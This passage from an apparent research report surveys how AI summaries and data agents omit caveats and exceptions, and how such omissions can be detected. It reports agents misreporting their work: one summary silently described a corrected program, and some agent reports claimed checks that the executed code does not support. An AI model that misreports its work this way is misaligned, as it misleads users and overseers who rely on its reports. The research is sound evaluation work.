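Another possible explanation comes from the survey by Peters and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave generics higher ratings than people did. Rewriting a generic in the past tense also lowered the models' ratings of how widely it applied by less than it lowered laypeople's. If a model treats "reduced" and "reduces" as nearly equivalent, it is probably less likely to preserve the difference. Peters and colleagues also suggest that developers, trying to limit misinformation, may have trained models to rely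 on scientific sources and inadvertently made them rely on those sources too much. But the survey measured ratings, and nobody has shown that the models that overrate generics most also write the most of them.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the failure of the accuracy request to the way people told not to think of a pink elephant can't help thinking of one. They describe this explanation as untested. A vague request to work step by step also raised DeepSeek's count from 46 to 68, so mentioning inaccuracy may not be the whole explanation.

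The best-supported factor is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, which the researchers could vary directly. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. This doesn't explain where the tendency to generalise comes from, but developers could try lowering the temperature. Most people can't, because chat websites often don't let users change it.

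### Omissions in AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note that the doctor will sign. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three published audits of such notes by human reviewers (lead authors Biro, Anderson and Kernberg). It reports that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in these audits.

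Those figures are shares of errors, not of notes, so a scribe that made 10 errors, 8 of them omissions, would have the same 80% share as one that made 500 errors, 400 of them omissions. The share also depends on what reviewers count as an error. If they count every unrecorded remark, omissions will make up most of the errors in almost any audit, because people say far more in a consultation than belongs in a note.

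In a census, *One note in three* (2026), the same team ran 142 consultations through three scribes already on the market. One scribe writes notes in two styles, which brought the total to 565 notes. Fox and colleagues report that 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Some of the failures were invented identity details or dates, which a real patient record would have filled in beforehand. Without those, the figure falls to 24.8%.

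Both percentages include errors of commission as well as omissions, so neither is an omission rate. Two of the three products, for example, described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, where there can't have been one. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information. A missing allergy is much like a missing scope condition. "The patient can take penicillin for this infection" is safe advice for most people, but the note has left out the allergy that makes this patient an exception.

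Notes written by clinicians have gaps too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them, from two public collections, with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Others were lost hedges, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis. A high share of omissions is therefore not peculiar to software, but these notes came from different consultations than those in the census, so the figures can't show whether scribes omit more than doctors do.

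A data report differs from both because its source is a table and the code's output, so a reviewer can't assume that 54% to 86.3% of its errors will be omissions. The reviewers' method is more useful here than those figures, since they could find the missing allergies only by going back to the consultation. This report later describes checks that do this automatically.

### Liver tests without age or sex

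In January 2026, the Guardian reported on AI Overviews, the automated summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), one of them wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The answer to a question about normal liver blood tests instead left out qualifiers. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) relays that it gave ranges of numbers without accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, so people might wrongly conclude that their results were healthy.

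Suppose the highest normal value of a liver test is 40 for men and 30 for women, and a summary says that anything up to 40 is normal. A woman with a result of 35 will think she is well, because the summary left out the words "for men". In the real case, experts called the information dangerous, and Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, calls it "bogus", so some of the numbers may also have been wrong. It isn't clear whether the web pages behind the real summary gave separate ranges for men and women. If they didn't, the summary repeated their omission.

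Google had described AI Overviews as "helpful" and "reliable". After the investigation, it removed them for some of the searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". A spokesperson told the Guardian that the company doesn't comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements. But Android Authority reports that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, warned that slightly different searches such as "lft reference range" still brought up the same summaries. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that she also objected that bold lists of numbers oversimplify complicated tests.

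Removing a summary protects only the people who type that exact question. Adding "ranges differ by sex and age, so use the one on your own lab report" would have protected readers however they worded the search. The case shows that a summary without a necessary qualifier can reach the public through a widely used product, but not how often this happens, because the journalists were looking for faults and didn't report how many answers were sound.

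### Care notes that differ only by gender

In the liver-test case, everyone saw the same summary, and it failed some groups more than others. A model can also leave out more when it writes about one group than about another. Rickman (2025) tested this at the London School of Economics in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real notes on the needs of 617 older people in London.

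Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a second version of each note that changed only the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". The study kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and, not counting gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. It also excluded notes that wouldn't make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Because the two inputs had the same content, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the models.

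Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women. Google's Gemma, also from 2024, showed several.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row helps to explain the others. Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the person. In one pair, the man's summary described him going to hospital after a fall and receiving treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". Both are accurate, but only the man's is specific enough for a social worker to plan care around.

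The differences came mainly from omission rather than from the model inventing illnesses for the men. Rickman searched all the summaries from the four models for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original notes and found only 18 cases, 11 of them about women.

The totals for physical health differ by only about 5%, but an average over thousands of summaries can conceal a few that omit a whole diagnosis. Two older models, BART and T5, had less consistent differences, though even one sentence could affect how a care worker treats someone. In one pair, BART added to the woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", and left this out of the man's.

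Rickman didn't measure whether anybody received less care. The notes were short and came from one part of London, and the versions of Llama 3 and Gemma were small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. Llama 3 had also cleaned up and rewritten all the notes before the test, which might have helped it summarise them evenly. On a separate set of about 400 invented notes, each model's results were similar to its earlier ones, so the difference between the models is probably not peculiar to the London records.

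Nothing in the woman's summary was wrong, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from it alone. An audit that measured only how much Gemma left out on average would also have missed it. Rickman found it by changing one detail and comparing the two results. An organisation could test its data reports the same way, for example by swapping the labels of two regions and checking whether the exceptions in each still appear.

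## False confidence: when a report gives no sign of its weak points

A report with no caveats reads the same whether the software looked for problems and found none, never looked, or found one and left it out. If such a report is wrong or incomplete, it is a silent failure, meaning a faulty result with no sign that anything is wrong.

How much readers can rely on a report without caveats depends on how often the data agent mentions exceptions when they exist. Suppose one table in five contains an exception that readers need to know about. If the agent never checks for exceptions, a report without caveats has a 20% chance of omitting one. If the agent mentions nine in ten exceptions and never invents any, the chance is about 2%, even though the two reports could be worded identically.

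A silent failure is different from a wrong probability. If an overconfident forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains 60% of the time, anybody can find the error by comparing the forecasts with the weather. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, cites research that found the same overconfidence in language models. But a report without caveats gives no probability to check. An agent could be rightly 99% sure that the average is £20 and still leave out the age split.

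Readers also cannot fully rely on a sentence such as "We checked for outliers." *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark for data agents, found that some final reports had no support in the code the agent had run. A false claim to have run a check probably does more harm than silence, because it gives readers a reason to stop looking.

### Unmentioned faults in an eye-clinic analysis

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) shows that a finished analysis can hide its weak points. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, covering 7,802 eyes with neovascular macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Other researchers had already published an analysis of these records, which could be compared with the agent's work.

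The study had 27 runs. In nine, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote an analysis plan from a short description of the outcomes and carried it out. In the last nine, it followed a plan the researchers supplied. One of these 18 analyses failed completely, which left 17 narrative summaries. A clinician compared them with the published paper on three criteria: interpretation, clinical implications, and coverage of the key findings. Eight summaries were satisfactory on all three, seven had a minor issue on one, and two had serious problems.

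Those figures aren't omission rates. Some summaries lost marks for adding a result that the paper didn't have, and a difference from one published paper isn't always a mistake. The individual faults are more informative:

- In seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan, 184 eyes were missing from one analysis. The code had used a strict limit (like "more than") where the published analysis had used an inclusive one (like "at least").
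- In one run, the first program crashed. The summary described the results of a corrected program without mentioning the change.
- In another, a programming fault reversed a result, so that patients who started with better eyesight seemed to keep good eyesight for less time. The summary called this paradoxical and presented it as a finding.

The missing eyes would be hard to catch by repeating the analysis. Two of the three versions of Claude tested made the same mistake in all three repeats, so a careful user who ran the analysis three times with either one would have found that the runs agreed.

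None of the runs tested an important assumption of the Cox model they used. The model uses a single ratio to describe how a characteristic such as age affects the rate of an event, and assumes that this ratio stays the same throughout the follow-up. For several important characteristics in these data, the ratio changed over time, which a single ratio hides. Only one run mentioned the assumption. The published models had the same problem, so it isn't peculiar to software. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

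### Catching silent errors while the agent works

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted silent errors on a much larger scale. They ran DS-STAR, an existing data agent that repeatedly reviews its own plan, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580. On 405 of those (38% of all tasks), it gave a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure.

In one task, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying which rows matched, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced a tidy table with 25 rows instead of five.

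Yan and colleagues built RADAR to catch such mistakes before they reach the answer. The agent has to submit each step as one of eight types of operation, with its inputs and settings written out. The runtime, which is the software that carries out the steps, keeps a record of what it has observed about every table. It compares each new step with that record. If the agent asks for rows where the country is "United States", for example, the check works like this:

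1. The runtime looks up the values it has recorded for the country column.
2. It tests whether the list is complete, by comparing the number of values on it with the number of different values in the column.
3. If the list is complete and contains only "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects the step and sends the list back to the agent.
4. If the runtime has seen only a preview of the column, it lets the step through, because "United States" might appear further down.
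5. If a filter or join runs but returns no rows, the runtime sends a warning with the relevant values. The agent decides what to do, since an empty result is sometimes correct.

If an agent filters the course data for "over 50" but the column uses "50 or over", it gets no rows and might then write a report that leaves out older participants.

| System | Silent errors in 1,054 tasks |
|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 |
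| RADAR | 289 |
| RADAR without the runtime checks | 377 |
| RADAR without its detailed first look at the files | 409 |

RADAR needed both parts to do well. It gave no answer on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR, so it didn't reduce silent errors by leaving more tasks unanswered.

The improvement was uneven, though. Among the answers each system delivered, wrong transformations, such as faulty joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Wrong choices of scope or data, which are much closer to a missing scope condition, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A runtime can't easily detect that the user's question was about different people, whereas it can check whether a value exists in a column.

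The counts leave out some failures. Yan and colleagues audited only the runs that scored zero, so partly correct answers may contain uncounted silent errors. The benchmarks also compare answers with an expected result, so if the task had been to calculate the average change in earnings, "£20" would count as a success whether or not the agent mentioned age. RADAR's warnings go to the agent, so a user who sees only the final answer may never learn that there was a conflict.

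### Scoring the data and the caveats separately

Chen and Arifuzzaman's benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, does check whether the agent mentions problems. It covers data preparation, which means turning raw files into a table ready for analysis. The agent submits its finished data files with a written answer. One program compares the data with the correct values, and another searches the answer for keywords that indicate a caveat. An agent passes only if it gets the data right and mentions the required hazards. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, an agent that prepared correct data but never mentioned a hazard would get full marks.

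The hazards are realistic. For example, one task uses the historical membership of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Calculating past returns from only today's members leaves out companies that failed or shrank, which makes the returns look too high.

The benchmark has ten datasets and 33 versions of the tasks. Within each dataset, the files and hazards stay the same while the instructions change. A bare version doesn't mention any hazards, so the agent has to notice them. Most of the other versions include a hint about one hazard, to test whether the agent can handle it once it has been pointed out. If an agent does well with the hints and badly without them, its main difficulty is noticing the hazards.

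Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, inside a scaffold (software that organises the model's work into stages). Before starting the usual work, the model reads the instructions and writes a short plan listing the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. Afterwards, the answer goes through a checking stage, which can send it back for another attempt.

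| Share of hazards mentioned | Haiku alone | Haiku with scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Main caveat rate | 74% | 90% |
| Hazards that the instructions didn't name | 57% | 74% |
| Hazards that a version required the agent to mention | 76% | 93% |

The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a main caveat rate of 85% without the scaffold. The second row is the most relevant to somebody who uploads a table and asks for a report, and about a quarter of the hazards in that row went unmentioned even with the scaffold.

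Planning seems to have produced most of the improvement. Chen and Arifuzzaman attributed 57% of the gain in the overall task score, which rose from 0.71 to 0.90, to planning and only 6% to the second attempts. Self-criticism may still be useful, because their checking stage used the answer and the result of a format test but didn't go back to the data, so it had little new evidence. They didn't break down the gain in the caveat rate in the same way.

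Another 48% of the gain in the score came from fixing a formatting error. (These shares add up to 111%, but tasks that got worse reduced the total by about 10%.) In 15% of its runs without the scaffold, Haiku put an otherwise acceptable answer inside an extra layer of formatting, which the scaffold's software removes, and the scoring program rejected it. Chen and Arifuzzaman couldn't recalculate the caveat rate with this repair alone, so some of the apparently new caveats may be ones that Haiku had already written.

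The keyword scoring is a bigger concern because an answer can contain the right words without understanding. The researchers saw a version of this in GPT-4o-mini, which repeated phrases from a dataset's documentation while its code did something else. The benchmark also doesn't report how often agents warn about hazards that aren't there. An agent that ended every answer with a long list of possible problems might get a high caveat rate.

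The gain may not carry over to other models, either. Neither GPT-4o-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved with the scaffold. Both are older and weaker than Haiku, and nobody has reported the same test on a stronger model.

### Can't see it, or nobody asked?

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure in data preparation is largely a problem of elicitation, because the model can produce many of the missing caveats but nothing in its routine prompts it to. The eye-clinic agent's 17 successful runs out of 18 seem to support this. If the conclusion is right, organisations could get many more caveats from the models they already use by changing the instructions.

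*SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) emphasizes information that the model doesn't receive. In it, an agent orders stock at a price from a database. Some records have faults that the price doesn't reveal. For instance, a price may be months out of date, but the agent isn't given the date. Four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, which costs about 15 times as much, never flagged a problem with the data. These faults led to a materially wrong order in 60% of cases with Haiku and 62% with Fable.

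However intelligent a model is, it can't recover a date it doesn't have. But it could still point out the missing check by writing "This price has no date, so it may be out of date", which none of the four models did. So even here, the models might include some of the missing caveats if asked, although Besanson didn't test this. The experiment covers one invented task and one company's models, and several of Besanson's other predictions failed.

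Sometimes the warning sign is in plain view. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested five agents that look up information with tools, and altered what the tools returned. When they asked for India's current population and supplied the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year, three of the five agents presented it as current. Across the five agents, the average was about 37 out of 40 on tool failures such as timeouts and error messages, but only 19 out of 40 on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. With the weakest agent, automatic retries took the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whatever fix they tried. (Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, and suggest treating this pattern as a hypothesis.)

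Some automated reports do disclose weak points. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents working on recordings of Quran recitation independently flagged the same training record as probably mislabelled. Nobody had asked them to look for such errors, and people later confirmed this one. But the agents had to explain why they stopped improving their results, which gave them a natural place to mention a record that no sensible rule could fit.

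It's more useful to sort these failures by where the missing information was, because "can't see it" and "nobody asked" are too coarse to cover them. The eye-clinic agent had no failed test to report because it had never run one, and asking made it do new work.

| Where the information was | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Outside everything the agent received | The date of a price, in Besanson | Supply it, or have other software check it |
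| In the data, but the agent ran no test | The Cox assumption in the eye-clinic study | Ask for the test |
| In text that the agent had already read | The census year, in Mazumder and Lia | Compare the report with the agent's inputs |

To ask for a test, somebody has to know which one is needed. The eye-clinic researchers named the diagnostics they wanted. A vaguer request may achieve much less. In Bluffbench2, a test of subtle plot artefacts, even the best models missed most of the artefacts after the user asked what they could see.

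An experiment could separate the explanations better than any of these studies do. An agent would analyze pairs of tables that are identical except that one contains an exception, both with and without an instruction to look for exceptions. Suppose that without the instruction, the agent writes a relevant caveat for 30% of the tables with an exception and 5% of the tables without one. The invented results below show what might happen with the instruction.

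| Exception present | No exception | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | The agent could find exceptions, but its routine didn't make it look or tell |
| 35% | 6% | The agent mostly can't find them |
| 80% | 75% | The agent just writes more caveats when asked |

DiscRun-Bench supplies only the first column, so it can't rule out that the scaffold worked partly by making Haiku more likely to write caveats of any kind. The experimenters would also need the agent's code and its output, to see whether the exception had already appeared in the runs without the instruction. If it had, the agent left it out when writing the report. They would need both the logs and the report to tell. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) had experts audit 60 final reports because an agent may run a flawed diagnostic and then not report it.

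### Why stock caveats don't help

If nothing else is at stake, the easiest way to stop an agent from being silent is to add "Results may vary by group" to everything it writes. The sentence is nearly always true. Its value to a reader depends on how much more often it appears when there is an exception than when there isn't:

odds of an exception after reading the caveat = odds before × (share of reports with an exception that have the caveat ÷ share of reports without one that have it).

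Suppose one table in five has an exception, as before, and the stock sentence appears in 90% of reports on tables with an exception and 85% of reports on tables without. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or 1.06, so reading the sentence hardly changes the odds of an exception. The table compares the stock sentence with a specific caveat, such as "Earnings fell by £70 among participants aged 50 or over", from an agent that finds fewer exceptions but rarely raises a false alarm.

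| | Stock sentence | Specific caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Appears when there is an exception | 90% | 60% |
| Appears when there is none | 85% | 5% |
| Chance of an exception if it appears | 21% | 75% |
| Chance of an exception if it doesn't | 14% | 10% |

Reading the stock sentence raises the reader's estimate of the chance of an exception from 20% to 21%. Reading the specific caveat raises it to 75%, and the absence of the specific caveat is also more reassuring than the absence of the stock sentence. But the stock sentence would score higher on any test that only counts how many exceptions come with a caveat, because it accompanies 90% of them and the specific caveat accompanies 60%.

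In a similar case, Besanson measured whether doubtful wording in the agents' answers distinguished faulty prices from sound ones. None of the four models scored above 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. Users therefore could not rely on the agents' expressions of doubt to identify which orders to worry about.

A stock caveat might still remind an inexperienced reader that groups can differ and prompt them to ask for a breakdown, but a fixed notice in the software would do this just as well. A specific caveat also identifies the group and the size of the difference. The city planning a course for older workers needs both to make its decision.

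### Findings that keep their query and filters

A report can also make the absence of caveats less ambiguous by recording how the software got each result. *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (Lin, Liu and Tang, 2026) describes a system called ComInsight that does this. Like an insight miner, ComInsight stores each basic finding as a record, but it also includes the query that produced the finding, written in SQL, a standard language for retrieving data. Anyone with access to the database can run the query again and see exactly which filters it used.

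ComInsight then links related findings and has a language model combine them. When it links an overall figure to the figure for one segment, it gives double weight to a segment that moves in the opposite direction. In the course data, that would favour linking the £20 rise with the £70 fall. Each combined finding keeps the queries from the findings that went into it.

On T2R-Bench, which tests reports written from industrial tables, ComInsight averaged 83.5%, compared with 64.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. Its score for covering the important information rose from about 50% to 74%. Lin and colleagues didn't measure caveats, so it isn't clear how many of the extra points it covered were exceptions.

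A query can support the numbers in a sentence without supporting the rest of it. In one of their examples, a report attributes slow revenue growth in North China to late deliveries, which affected 38% of orders there and 12% in East China. Queries can confirm both percentages, but not that the delays held back revenue. (For causal links, the system also requires a statistical test of whether one series helps to predict the other, and a language model's judgement that the cause is plausible. Neither is strong evidence of a cause.)

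*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of data agents, points out that a correct final answer doesn't show that the agent did the intended analysis. If a user asks for revenue without trial accounts, and those accounts brought in no revenue this quarter, a query that doesn't exclude them still gives the right answer, but the same query may give a wrong one next quarter.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose an "execution contract" to catch this, a short record of what the agent intends to calculate that software can compare with the query. For the course report, it might look like this:

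| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000 participants |
| Filters | None |
| Grouped by | Nothing |
| Measure | Average change in weekly earnings |

Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered only 20 to 24 of 100 database questions under each of three sets of instructions, one of which required a contract. Between 46% and 59% of the correct answers came from queries that failed a checking program. Those percentages are very uncertain because there were so few correct answers. The program could also reject a valid query that was merely written differently from the reference solution, so the true share of lucky answers is probably lower. The contract didn't clearly help, since the differences between the three sets of instructions could easily be chance.

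Even so, the city can see from "Grouped by: Nothing" that no age comparison went into the £20 figure, which it couldn't tell from the figure alone. But the label doesn't show whether the agent compared the age groups in another query and discarded the result. ComInsight's filter removes about 85% of the basic findings before the report is written, and a reader who sees only the surviving queries can't tell what else the software tried.

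The report would need to list its checks as well as its findings so that readers could tell whether a missing caveat means a check found nothing or was never run. For the course, the list could read: "We compared earnings by age, sex and region, and only age made a clear difference. We did not check for mistyped entries." Software should compile the list from its record of the code that ran, because a language model writing without that record could include a check that never happened.

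## Testing a report for what it leaves out

A reviewer can find false statements by comparing each sentence of a report with the data. A missing caveat leaves no sentence to check, so the reviewer first has to work out what the report should have contained. LLM judges are the standard automatic reviewers for AI-written clinical notes. Most tests of such reviewers come from medicine, and they show that LLM judges are much better at finding errors in a text than omissions.

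### Gaps are harder to notice than additions

AbsenceBench (Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference outside medicine. As Fox and colleagues summarise it, language models compared an original document with an edited copy. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of changes a model finds with the share of its reported changes that are real. The models scored between 86% and 99.5% on inserted passages, depending on the kind of document, and an average of 56.9% lower on deleted passages.

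Fu and colleagues argue that a language model misses omissions because it works by weighing how much each piece of text matters to the others, and a gap contains no text to weigh. When they marked each deletion with a placeholder, the models regained much of their lost performance. A reviewer can't do this without already knowing where the gaps are. The models in AbsenceBench also had the complete original, which no reviewer of a data report has.

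In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness. They gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had them either judge each word separately or list all the words that fitted the rule. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in their main series, had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing, even though the prompt included all the words.

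They also gave models finished lists to review, some with planted errors. The models' detection rate was 30 percentage points above their false-alarm rate for words that didn't belong, but only 9 points above it for missing words, which could be chance. On lists of synonyms, their false-alarm rate for missing words was 27 points higher than their detection rate.

Two remedies worked on the word lists. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, it was almost as good at listing as at judging. Several smaller models scored about 0.98 or higher when they wrote the rule as a short program for a computer to apply. But both remedies depend on having a compact rule. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests for computer programs, where no such rule exists, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but made no difference for GPT-5.1.

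Code can apply a rule like "list every group of at least 50 people whose average earnings fell" to a table without missing any, but it can't do the same with "list everything the reader ought to know." A reviewer of data reports has both kinds of task.

### Clinical notes with one known flaw each

Testing whether a judge can find omissions requires knowing for certain what is missing. Fox and colleagues couldn't use existing clinical notes as they were, since even those written by clinicians had gaps. They started from transcripts of 117 consultations, listed the facts that each one established, and corrected the notes to match. Then they made 500 flawed copies, each differing from its corrected note by a single change. In 298 they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered something.

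Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact from a note passed a later check. In most of the others, the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an LLM judge that read both the transcript and the note. The versions combined three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that nothing important was missing, whether it gave a yes/no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge scored a flawed note below the matching clean note, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5.

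The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on notes with something added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on notes with something missing. The version that scored 0.50 checked only whether the notes' statements were supported, which doesn't test for omissions, but adding a question about completeness helped surprisingly little.

| Attempted remedy | Average gain on omissions |
|---|---|
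| Ask about completeness as well as support | 0.052 |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | 0.053 |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | 0.036 |
| Add an instruction to report omissions | 0.051 |
| Let an optimising program rewrite the instructions | 0.004 |

(The last two figures come from single comparisons, and the last is the gain on consultations that the optimiser hadn't seen.)

These scores overstate how well the judges would do in ordinary use, where there is no clean copy of the note for comparison. Given a single note, the two yes-or-no versions that checked for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the clean ones. The best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

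These results come mainly from one family of models, which had no room to reason before answering. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, it showed the same gap between additions and omissions. But one of the two designs flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and less than 4% of the clean ones, so a better model can detect some omissions with an ordinary prompt. (This model couldn't run without reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.)

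### Listing the facts first

What helped most was replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works as follows:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes facts that are duplicates or lack support, and grades the rest by how serious their loss would be. About 38 facts remain.
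3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and gives a separate verdict on it.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

In the final evaluation of 495 pairs, the pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the notes without one. It found 39.7% of the omissions graded critical.

The list of facts alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. On a subset of the pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57. It scored 0.63 when it had the list but still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.79.

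The last step, combining the verdicts, also affects how many omissions are found. The share of facts that a note covers is a weak signal of a single omission, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers it by less than three percentage points. Clean notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on this share found 7.6% of the omissions in the subset, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6% from the same verdicts. An overall quality score for a data report would probably hide a missing caveat in the same way.

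The other successful method used instructions that the optimising program had written during a failed search. They told the judge to list the facts and check them one by one, but the judge's answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens, too few to do this. Once Fox and colleagues let it reason at length, the same instructions found 36.9% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. This method costs about 5 cents a note, against 45 cents for the pipeline. But it only gives the note a low score, while the pipeline names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin.

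The pipeline needs an ordinary judge alongside it because it is poor at spotting additions. An invented fact doesn't reduce how much of the transcript a note covers. Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is missing from a note but the fact still appears elsewhere in it, nearly always under another heading. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes.

A similar failure can occur in data reports. Suppose the training-course report describes the age split on its second page but leaves it out of the summary. The report would pass a check of the whole document, but a reader who stops at the summary would never see the age split. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, and an organisation could do the same with a report's summary.

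The evidence that the pipeline is right when it disagrees with an ordinary judge is encouraging but thin. A doctor who was also one of the paper's authors reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which method had produced which verdict, and sided with the pipeline on all ten.

Human reviewers also miss a lot. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions. Unlike the judges, the doctors caught about the same share of planted errors as of omissions. Their task was different, so their results aren't directly comparable with the judges' scores.

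Using the method on data reports would require a different kind of list. A transcript contains a limited number of facts, but a table with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns alone, and most of the breakdowns would interest nobody. The organisation would have to choose breakdowns in advance, and code would calculate them along with the largest and smallest entries. Then a judge could answer closed questions such as "Does the summary say that earnings fell among participants aged 50 or over?" These questions would be fairly easy to answer, but choosing the breakdowns is difficult, and the test would still miss any exception that no breakdown covers.

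### Altering the source

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) test whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the summary becomes less likely given the changed source. They do not search the summary for the fact itself.

Suppose a full report says that older participants' earnings fell by £70, and somebody wants to know whether a summary covers this. The method replaces £70 with £40 in the full report and leaves the summary alone. A language model calculates how probable the summary's wording is, given each version of the report. If the summary says "older participants lost £70", it should become much less probable after the change. If it doesn't mention them, its probability should barely move. In symbols, the measure is

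Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source),

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability of each token in the summary. A small Δ suggests an omission. The full method averages Δ over as many as three different replacements.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a fact that the other left out. About a quarter of the facts were qualifications, which are close to caveats. They measured how often the method rated a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four different models, where guessing would score 0.5. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64, although several of these text-comparison methods were the researchers' own approximations of published tools.

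Changing an unrelated fact brought the score down to about 0.54, so the method does respond to the particular fact, but it also responds to wording. When the researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning, the probability of the summary often changed too, and subtracting this effect lowered the scores to between 0.59 and 0.62. Most of the apparent success may therefore come from the summary sharing words with the source.

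The method also requires someone to name the fact in advance, so it can help check whether shortening removed a known exception, but it can't discover an unknown one.

### Learning from past summaries what matters

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) deals with the choice of facts instead. Doctors have summarized hospital stays for decades, and what they included shows what they thought mattered. The researchers took the notes from 5,000 stays, 2.9 million sentences in all, and had a language model label whether each sentence's content appeared in the doctor's summary. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels.

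For a new stay, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a doctor would be to include it in a summary. An LLM judge then checks the AI-written summary for the top 100, and the software lists any that are missing. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model rate every sentence.

For each of 25 summaries, two doctors reviewed up to ten suggested omissions from each of two systems, without knowing which system made which suggestion. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 suggestions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.3 from a system that used a language model to judge importance. Requiring both doctors to agree would have been a stricter test. The result also doesn't show how many omissions both systems missed, or how often OmitEHR would suggest omissions in a complete summary.

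A company with years of reports by its own analysts could train a similar model. But the model would learn the analysts' habits along with their judgement. If they rarely broke results down by age, the model would learn to treat that breakdown as unimportant and would pass reports that leave it out.

### What a pass is worth

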